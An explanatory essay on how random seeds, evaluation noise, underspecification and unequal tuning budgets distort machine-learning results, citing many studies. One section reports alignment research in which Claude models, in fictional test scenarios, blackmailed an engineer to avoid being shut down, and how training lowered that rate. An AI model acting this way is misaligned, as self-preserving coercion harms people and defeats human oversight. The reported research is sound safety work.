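After only 4 passes through the training data, a run that is ahead on half of the test set is usually ahead on the other half too. The same is true when BERT-Large, a language model, is fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, so fine-tuning it many times and keeping the best run gives a better model. With the smaller BERT-Base, this mostly selects lucky runs. The top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

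The third exception depends on the test data rather than the recipe. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and also tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. The true spread on the drawings was 0.257 points, more than seven times the spread on ordinary ImageNet photographs. With that spread, a typical set of 50 runs includes two models whose accuracy on drawings differs by over a point. So the choice of seed may matter a good deal for the data a team's users have, even if it hardly matters for the data the team tests on.

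A small change in the observed spread can also accompany a large change in the true spread. When Jordan doubled the learning rate of the 64-pass recipe from 0.5 to 1.0, the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance rose about fivefold. Average accuracy also began to fall at that learning rate. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not make the models differ significantly in quality.

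### Thirty math problems

Tests of language models involve another kind of chance, because a model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. The same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, without any retraining. On a benchmark of N problems with an average success rate p, the standard deviation of a score from one attempt per problem is

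√( p(1 − p) / N )

AIME'24, a popular benchmark taken from a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. With a success rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance behind those 9 points into a part from the model's answers and a part from the choice of questions. If a model has an even chance on every problem, all 9 points come from its answers and will show up when the test is repeated. If it always solves 15 of the problems and never solves the other 15, repeating the test gives the same score, but the score could still have been 9 points higher or lower with 30 other problems of the same kind. Repeated tests on the same questions therefore underestimate the uncertainty.

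Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the variation in scores that comes from generating answers. They tested nine models on three mathematics benchmarks with 20 random seeds each, and did not retrain the models, so the seeds affected only the answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40 problems. The same model's AIME'24 score also varied by as much as 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds.

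The team then retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds on the smallest benchmarks and three on the others. Several of these models came from applying reinforcement learning to the same starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These are some of the AIME scores in percent, with standard deviations across seeds:

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
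| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of Open-RS reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged that DeepScaleR was the only model built on this starting point that improved robustly across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning did better with other starting models. For example, it raised a small Qwen math model's score on the 500-problem benchmark MATH500 from 51.7% to 73.5%, a gain far too large to be due to chance.

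The paper's opening figure makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is. It compares the improvements with the range of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. STILL-3's lead of 6 points on AIME'24 is about 2.6 times its standard error. One lead that large is unsurprising among dozens of comparisons, though. It also shrank to 1.7 points on AIME'25, while DeepScaleR's lead stayed at about 8.

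Repeated tests of the starting model also leave out much of the variation. At a success rate of 28.7%, the formula gives a total standard deviation of 8.3 points for 30 problems, but the standard deviation across the ten repeats was only 4.8 points. Squaring the ratio suggests that variation in the model's answers accounts for roughly a third of the variance and the choice of problems for the rest.

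Wang recommends comparing two models question by question, since similar models tend to find the same questions hard. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half of the problems have to differ by about 11 percentage points for an ordinary comparison to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the results by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

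### Retraining a language model

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested released models without repeating the training, so their results apply to those particular models and can't show whether a second run of the DeepScaleR recipe would give the same improvement.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. They generated answers by always taking the most probable token, so sampling added no randomness to the scores. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 test items. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

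Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variance as "roughly twice as large" as the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points for a benchmark of this size. They seem to be comparing the 7.7-point range with the 3.4-point margin, neither of which is a variance. If the margin is the usual 95% one, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The three runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which is about 2.5 times as large, and the variance is more than six times as large. But three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. The paper's 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so we can be fairly confident only that the training variation exceeded the sampling error.

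The low run also left out the requested final answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other runs, and did much worse on logic questions. Two good runs and one bad one look more like an occasional failure than even scatter around an average. Other properties varied little between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

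Results from other language model recipes have varied less between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to improve programming ability, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and around 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter ones, with three seeds each. In *SD-Search* (2026), which trained models to answer questions using a search engine, the average score varied by 0.8 points across five seeds. Seed variance differs so much between recipes that a team can't safely rely on an estimate from someone else's.

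A team that can't repeat a run can use its checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, to estimate roughly how much scores would vary between runs. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter language models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks on which scores varied most between these models were largely the ones on which scores also varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run. The checkpoint variation accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in their sensitivity to starting weights, and 86% for data order. However, a team can't tell from one successful run that every third run fails, and it can't use checkpoints tested on the same questions to measure how much scores depend on the choice of questions.

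### Changing one bit

A random seed usually controls several choices at once, so changing it doesn't show which of them causes the variation. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, gave each choice its own seed. For each source of randomness, they trained a 14-layer CIFAR-10 image classifier 100 times while holding the other sources fixed. One source, the cuDNN software library, runs faster if its arithmetic is allowed to vary slightly between runs. That variation has no seed, so they could only switch it on or off.

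The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 for the order of the data, 0.23 for the random cropping and flipping of images, and 0.22 for cuDNN alone. If these sources contributed separately, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. With everything varying, it was only 0.26, so each source by itself produced nearly the whole spread.

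This led them to look for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They picked one weight in the network at random and changed it by a single bit, the smallest step the computer can represent. A weight of −0.0066514308 might become −0.0066514313. Everything else stayed identical. After three passes through the data, one such pair of networks had accuracies of 41.27% and 30.85%. By the end of training the two were close again, at 90.12% and 90.0%.

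Over 100 runs, each with a different single-bit change, the standard deviation was 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when every source varied. That is about 80% of the standard deviation, or 65% of the variance. Two networks that differed by one bit at the start disagreed on 10.6% of test images, almost as often as when every source varied (10.7%). Summers and Dinneen got similar results with a small language model and on ImageNet. The variation did not appear in networks with no hidden layer, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to bring it back.

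Jordan confirmed the result by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the training data, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, while networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. Together with the result from the split test set, this suggests that in long training runs a tiny change affects which images the network gets wrong but has little effect on how many it would get wrong in general.

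A small change to a network has more effect the earlier in training it is made. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all other randomness, changed a network slightly at a chosen moment, and continued training both the original and the altered copy. They then averaged the two networks' weights in various proportions. A large rise in loss for these mixtures means that the networks reached separate solutions. Changing one weight at the start was enough to cause such a rise. The same small changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large changes had any effect.

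Summers and Dinneen had found nearly the full variation even when they introduced randomness after 50 of 500 passes. This doesn't conflict with the result from Kwok and colleagues, who made only one change, because Summers and Dinneen continued the randomness until the end of training.

A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network made training less sensitive to small changes, but it was still sensitive at the start. Pretrained networks were far less sensitive than randomly initialized ones, though more pretraining sometimes made language models more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning.

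### When the seed stays the same

Fixing the seed does not guarantee a repeatable result, because changing a single bit is enough to change the outcome of training. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in whatever order the numbers become available. They round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum.

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured the effect on ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, again on CIFAR-10. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points over 50 runs with the same seed and 2.7 points over 50 runs with different seeds. They conclude from the ratio, 0.74, that the processor accounts for about 74% of the standard deviation. But it is the variances of independent sources that add, so the processor's share should be calculated as 0.74², or about 55% of the variance. The seeds would then contribute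 the other 45%, a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which is nearly as much as the processor's.

Even 55% is a rough figure. With 50 runs in each group, the 95% interval for the share is about 31% to 96%, assuming the scores are normally distributed. Dividing the variance into shares also assumes that the sources act separately, which they did not in the experiments by Summers and Dinneen. The accuracies in this experiment also varied about ten times as much as in the other CIFAR-10 experiments described here. Independent errors on 10,000 images can't produce a standard deviation above 0.5 points, so the models must have differed in quality.

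Some training setups repeat exactly. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas trained a 163-million-parameter language model twice with the same seed, on different machines more than a month apart, and the weights were identical to the last bit. Changing the seed from 42 to 67 lowered the loss from 3.692 to 3.654. That drop of 0.038 is larger than the 0.014 improvement Thomas had earlier credited to gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient.

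Thomas then varied the starting weights and the later randomness separately, with three runs each. The standard deviations were 0.012 and 0.009, compared with 0.015 when both varied. The two separate variances add up to roughly the combined variance, unlike those in the long image-classification runs. Three runs are too few to establish this, but Jordan also found that fixing some of the random choices reduced the spread when training was short. Thomas trained the model for only one pass through its data, so the finding that any one source of randomness produces the full spread may not carry over to language models trained for a single pass.

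### Unpredictable runs with a known distribution

A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow until they determine the outcome. The single-bit experiments suggest that training is somewhat chaotic. This strengthens the main objection to inferring from sensitivity that practitioners' understanding is shallow, which is that they could know the distribution of results without being able to predict any one run, as with rolls of a die.

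The analogy with chaos is loose. In a simple chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially at first, but Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth in their networks. The objection doesn't depend on exponential growth, though, and Jordan showed that the spread of results can be predictable.

Consider a classifier that sorts images into cats and other animals. Suppose that among the images that a share q of runs call cats, a share q really are cats. Trained networks approximately have this property, which researchers call *calibration*. The runs that say "not a cat" are wrong about the real cats, which gives an error rate of q(1 − q). The runs that say "cat" are wrong about the other animals, which adds another q(1 − q). The total error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), while the variance of a run's result on any one of these images is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaged over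 a test set of n images, and ignoring the small true differences between models, this gives

variance of test error ≈ error rate / 2n

For an error rate of 5% on 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Jordan checked it on 511 two-way classification tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it accounted for 99.6% of the differences in spread between them. Practitioners can use it to estimate the spread from the error rate without repeating the training dozens of times. They can also use it to predict the effect of a larger test set. Doubling the test set, for example, would halve the variance.

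This is an understanding of one aspect of training, but it is narrow. The formula takes the error rate as an input, so practitioners can't use it to predict how a different learning rate would change that rate. It also leaves out true differences between models, which make up most of the variance in recipes like fine-tuning BERT-Large. For those recipes, practitioners still have to measure the distribution of results across runs.

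The objection also doesn't show that practitioners know how their own recipes' scores are distributed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that they had assumed, without testing it, that a recipe would score the same if they ran it twice. For several weeks they blamed their training data for disappointing scores, and they built five more datasets to fix the problem. When they repeated a run with new seeds, they had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down. They could have known much earlier that scores like 68.7 were possible, even though they could not have predicted that particular score.

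## Looking for differences that equal scores hide

A practitioner who runs a recipe fifty times and gets nearly the same accuracy each time can predict the next run's accuracy, but may not know how the resulting model will behave. The single-bit experiments showed that two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right. Such models can also respond differently to inputs that the test doesn't include.

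### What a recipe and its test leave open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary choices such as the seed then determine which of these models the procedure returns.

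One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only the difference between the two terms. The growth rate is 0.3 per day both with β = 1.3 and D = 1 and with β = 0.4 and D = 10, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 3% of the population would have the one-day illness at its peak, compared with about 40% for the ten-day illness. When the team fitted β and D by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

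Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of training data that reward a model for relying on the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues mention a classifier of skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Ink predicts cancer in such data, so we would expect every seed to produce a model that relies on it. If models with and without this defect had fit the data equally well, the defect would have appeared with only some seeds. Comparing seeds helps to tell these problems apart, but it can't reveal a defect that every run shares.

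### Fifty image classifiers

To look for underspecification in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger pretrained classifier, 30 times with different seeds and ways of drawing the new starting weights. They then tested all the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on altered copies of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. These are the average accuracies in percent, with standard deviations across runs:

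| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50 runs differ by about half a point on ordinary photographs and by about 11 points on pixelated ones. Luck on individual images can't explain the wider gap. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but the observed standard deviation on pixelated photographs is 2.4 points.

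Picking the run with the best accuracy on ordinary photographs would not have helped much in finding one that did well on altered images. For every type of alteration, the 95% interval for the correlation between the two scores included zero. This is not very surprising, because the runs hardly differed in their real accuracy on ordinary photographs. The team found that the spread in those scores was about what chance errors would produce, and Jordan later found the same with far more runs.

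The recipe determined accuracy much more tightly on some tests than on others. Accuracy varied little on brightness-altered images and on ObjectNet. BiT was more accurate on every test in the table, but its spread in accuracy was about 20 times as large on contrast-altered images as on ordinary ones, so a better model does not necessarily come from a recipe whose results vary less.

The same pattern appears in recent speech models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six seeds gave word error rates within 0.04 points of one another on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but up to 8.57 points apart on another collection, Common Voice.

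### Fifty language models

Few groups have pretrained the same language model many times, because it is so expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to Pythia, an openly released family of models. The new runs used nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size with the originals. Each run took 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens. The seeds changed both the starting weights and which examples went into each batch.

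Most results varied little between seeds. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and larger models did better except on tests where every model scored near chance. The team also trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech and names, from the models' internal activations. This information became readable mostly between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, whatever the seed.

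Two runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Their weight statistics had diverged from the usual pattern long before that, but the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computing time. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the experiment can't establish how common such failures are.

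Similar accuracy also concealed a good deal of disagreement. The team measured how often two models chose the same answer using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. On four-option questions with 25% chance agreement, two models with that κ give the same answer about 62% of the time. κ had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models still scored poorly. The team suspects that they were all giving the same wrong answers.

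Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the PolyPythias models to measure disagreement token by token. Their measure is the KL divergence between the probabilities p and q that two models assign to the next token s:

KL = Σ p(s) ln( p(s) / q(s) )

Suppose the next word is "coat" and two models each give it a probability of 0.5, so both have a loss of 0.69. One model gives "hat" 0.4 and "scarf" 0.1, and the other swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence between their predictions is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln ¼, or about 0.42, even though their losses are equal.

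The researchers averaged this quantity over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all models give every token nearly the same probability, and the divergence between them hardly changes.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they quickly become less alike as they start to use context, which each does in its own way.
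4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

The loss improved throughout, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the third phase. The models ended up closest on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of." They were further apart on rare tokens at the end of training than before it. The figures for the largest size need some caution, because the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues chose include seed 3, one of the two outliers, so four of the ten possible pairs involve it.

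All of these models are small by current standards, and the evidence from larger ones is thinner but points the same way. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with three seeds. Its average score on practical tasks varied by only 0.5 points across seeds. On a test of grammar, however, the apparent effect of the paper's new method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so the seed determined whether the method seemed to help or hurt.

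### Answers that flip between seeds

Changing the random seed in fine-tuning can also change many individual answers while leaving the average score almost unchanged. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned two language models with ten seeds each on a range of classification tasks. On MultiRC, where the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct, Llama3.2-3B averaged 80.1% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.57 points, which is stable by the usual standards. (The paper labels this figure a variance, but its formula gives a standard deviation.)

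Yet two runs gave different answers to 13.3% of the questions on average. They were both right on 73.5% and both wrong on 13.2%. Since each question has only two answers, exactly one run is right whenever they disagree. Changing the seed therefore corrects 6% to 7% of the answers and makes about as many wrong. Two models with this accuracy and independent errors would disagree on about 32% of questions, so the runs still had many errors in common.

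Bui and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA, a method that updates only a small number of additional weights. Llama's accuracy varied less between seeds than RoBERTa-large's on most tasks, but its individual answers did not consistently vary less. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't show whether LoRA caused the difference in accuracy variation.

### Two training sets, one test score

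Equal scores can also hide the effect of a deliberate change to the recipe. One example comes from *alignment training*, in which developers try to make a model behave as they intend. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes did serious harm in fictional scenarios, including one in which a model acting on its own could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to fix this. The first was to generate thousands of scenarios similar to the test and train Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the model's values and ethics lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses, about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

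They then tried quite different data, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on just 3 million tokens of this data matched the best result on the test. The model trained on advice also did better on separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. Training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehavior on those audits.

Released models showed a similar difference. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. These two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence about the training data.

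The developers could have foreseen some of this. A test becomes less informative when a model trains on close copies of it, and they knew to keep the audits separate, which is how they found the problem. The original failure also had a warning sign, since nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat, while the test required tool use. But chat data had been enough for earlier models that people used mostly for chatting, and knowing about the gap would not have led anyone to expect blackmail in particular.

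Kutasov and colleagues had much less idea how large the effects would be. They write that they were surprised by how little the first dataset helped, and that adding tool descriptions to other training data helped even though the tasks never required the tools. When they left out the last step in producing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. Nothing in their account suggests that they could have predicted a difference of that size.

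They did expect training on documents about those principles to work well, and combining those documents with fictional stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But they published their reasons along with the results, so this is only weak evidence of foresight. They also say that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict what their methods will do in new settings.

### Comparing seeds on chosen behaviors

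A team can look for hidden differences with a fairly simple procedure, based on the one that D'Amour and colleagues used:

1. Before looking at any results, list the behaviors that the intended use requires, and write down how large a difference would matter for each.
2. Find or build a test for each behavior, and keep it out of both training and the choice of hyperparameters.
3. Run the recipe with several seeds and check that the headline scores are about equal.
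4. Score every run on every behavior. Compare the spread with the one that chance errors would produce, and with the difference that matters.
5. Check whether the headline score predicts the behavior. If it does, selecting runs by that score may be enough.

Writing down a limit in advance makes the results easier to interpret. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same data with five seeds. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. If a team had decided beforehand to release no model scoring above 0.8, the seed would have determined whether it released this one. Without a limit, the team could easily persuade itself that either score was acceptable.

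The procedure can produce false alarms when a team tests many behaviors or small groups. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers of skin conditions and compared their accuracy on patients with different skin types. Accuracy varied more between classifiers on some skin types than it did overall, but the variation was larger than chance would easily explain for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03). By chance alone, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value that low about 11% of the time. The researchers rightly call the result exploratory.

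It can also miss real differences. If a defect affects one run in ten, all ten runs in a sample will be free of it about 35% of the time. Averages can hide such differences too, as in the pendulum task. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that runs also split into two groups on some language-model abilities.

Another difficulty is that many teams have the resources to repeat only the fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation of each model's gender-occupation associations with US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so a team that started from one pretrained copy would have seen only part of the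 range.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind on 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds. Among models whose final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, generalization after fine-tuning varied 7.2-fold. Only 15 of the 278 models generalized well. Two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as a random choice of 27 models would have included. For most models, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

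### Differences that don't matter

Much of this divergence may not matter. If someone wants to forecast only next week's infections in the early epidemic, both pairs of values for β and D give the same answer. Two language models that prefer different words where either would do are equally useful. D'Amour and colleagues accept that some aspect of a complex model will almost certainly remain underspecified. They see the challenge as making sure that the aspects an application depends on are specified.

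This reply seems right, and it limits what a difference between seeds can show about practitioners. If users never submit pixelated images, a team can be unaware of which ones its classifier would get wrong without misunderstanding anything. But a team that treats 50 models as interchangeable because their ordinary accuracies match, and then sends one to users with poor cameras, has made a mistake about its own training recipe.

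Whether a difference matters can also depend on who is affected. If a company uses a model to estimate what share of its reviews are favorable, answers that change with the seed mostly cancel out. But a patient could get a different diagnosis depending on the seed, even if the models are equally accurate overall.

The reply works only if the team knows how people will use the model. Anthropic's chat-based training was adequate for a chatbot, but its gaps began to matter when people gave the models tools and let them act on their own.

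## Giving every method the same tuning

A new method can beat an old one just because its developers tried more settings for it. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores across randomly chosen settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 5 settings scores about 2.3 points above a typical setting, and the best of 50 scores about 4.5 points above it. If a team tries 50 settings for its own method and 5 for the baseline, its method will seem about 2 points better. Running more random seeds won't correct this, because it only makes the comparison between the two chosen settings more precise. The team has to give both methods the same *tuning budget*, which is the number of settings it tries for a method before reporting a result.

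### An old network and two new ones

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) looked for this mistake in language model research. At the time, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory from each word to the next. The standard design was the LSTM, from 1997, but several newer designs had better published scores. One was the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN), which passes its memory through several layers of processing for every word. Another, called NAS, came from neural architecture search, in which a program tests thousands of candidate designs and keeps the best.

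The team gave all three designs the same number of weights and used an automated tuner to choose the learning rate, weight decay and several other settings. The tuner ran until it seemed to stop finding improvements, which took about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM. These are the perplexities (lower is better) on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text.

| Design | Earlier published result (24 to 28 million weights) | After equal tuning (24 million weights) |
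|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

With the same tuning, the LSTM went from trailing NAS by 5 points to leading it by 1.4. Its perplexity fell by almost 11 points, while the RHN's fell by about 3. Melis and colleagues think the RHN most likely improved less because its developers had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development." They credit both tuning and careful model specification for the improvements. Another group working in parallel reached a perplexity of 57.3 with an LSTM of the same size, so the result doesn't depend on one team's code.

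When the team retrained its best models with new seeds, perplexity varied by about 0.4. They considered a gap of 1.0 reliable, and the LSTM led NAS by 1.4. However, they had tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers and NAS with only one, so the LSTM had three chances to do well. With one layer each, the two were effectively tied, at 59.5 and 59.7. On a second collection of text, Wikitext-2, the one-layer LSTM beat NAS by 65.9 to 69.8. The safest conclusion is that the old design was at least as good as its successors.

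The paper also contains a small arithmetic error. The team found that most settings fairly close to the LSTM's best ones came within 3 points of the best perplexity. They then estimated how many trials a simple grid would need to get that close, with five values for each of six hyperparameters. They give 6⁵, or nearly 8,000, but the correct number is 5⁶, or 15,625. The corrected figure strengthens their case for the automated tuner, which needed only about a tenth as many trials. It also shows how hard the comparison was without such a tuner. Even a team that ran the full grid would only get within about 3 points of the best result, so it could have ranked the LSTM and NAS either way.

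### Scores as a function of the tuning budget

Few teams can afford to tune every method until nothing improves, and with fewer trials a different method may come out ahead. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore proposed reporting the expected best validation score for every budget up to the number of trials a team has run. The calculation assumes random search, in which each trial draws its settings independently from ranges chosen in advance. The chance that n trials all score v or lower is the chance that one trial does, raised to the power n. This gives

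expected best of n trials = Σ v × [ P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ ]

where the sum goes over all possible scores v.

Suppose method A scores 80 with any settings. Method B scores 90 with one setting in ten and 70 with the rest. The chance that n trials of B all miss the good settings is 0.9ⁿ, so

B's expected best = 90 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 70 × 0.9ⁿ = 90 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ

B's expected best score is 72 after one trial, 79.4 after six, 80.4 after seven and 87.6 after twenty, so B overtakes A's 80 at the seventh trial. A team that tries two settings per method and a team that tries fifty will usually reach opposite conclusions, and each will be right for the number of settings it tried. Luck still matters near the crossing point, because after seven trials 48% of teams will have seen only 70s from B and will think A is better by 10 points.

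Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real comparisons. On a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had a higher expected accuracy than a neural network for budgets of up to about 10 trials. Beyond that, the neural network was better. In another experiment, they measured the budget in computing time:

- With less than 2 hours, a classifier that used simple word vectors did best.
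- With 6 hours to a day, it was better to add the outputs of a pretrained language model and leave that model's weights alone.
- With 10 days, it was better to fine-tune the language model as well.

An earlier paper had concluded that leaving the weights alone was preferable, which was true only for the middle budgets.

The curves can also give a rough idea of how much tuning went into a published score. Among the models from the paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the simplest baseline needed about 2 random trials to match its published accuracy, and the paper's new model needed about 20. With a large budget, every model did substantially better than its published score. These estimates are indirect, because the original researchers may have tuned by hand and the number of trials depends on the ranges searched.

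If tuning budgets are unequal, a win by the method with the smaller budget is still informative, because further tuning can't lower its best validation score. If the method with the larger budget wins, the reader can't tell whether the method or the extra tuning made the difference. But papers seldom give enough detail to tell which case applies. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a major conference on language processing. While 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

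A tuning curve is an estimate and can be wrong. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula gives biased estimates from a limited set of trials, and found that the estimates tend to be too low. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, found that luck in which settings a team draws matters much more than this bias. They compared an LSTM with a simpler network using different sets of 25 trials, and whether the LSTM ever overtook the simpler network depended on the set.

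Lourie and colleagues developed confidence bands that contain the whole true curve with a stated probability. Using 48 trials for each of two versions of the language model DeBERTa, they found strong evidence that the newer version was better at every budget. So a few dozen trials can be enough when the difference is large. But they provide little information about larger budgets. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), bands of this kind from 48 trials became uninformative for budgets above 8. The paper extends its estimates to larger budgets by assuming that scores near the best settings follow a particular mathematical form.

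### Optimizers and an untuned baseline

Unequal tuning has also exaggerated recent progress in *optimizers*, the rules that turn gradients into changes in the weights. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for training language models, and many papers have claimed that their replacements are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW.

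They defined speedup by the amount of training data needed to reach a given loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to reach a loss that a new optimizer reaches after 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters (weights) on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

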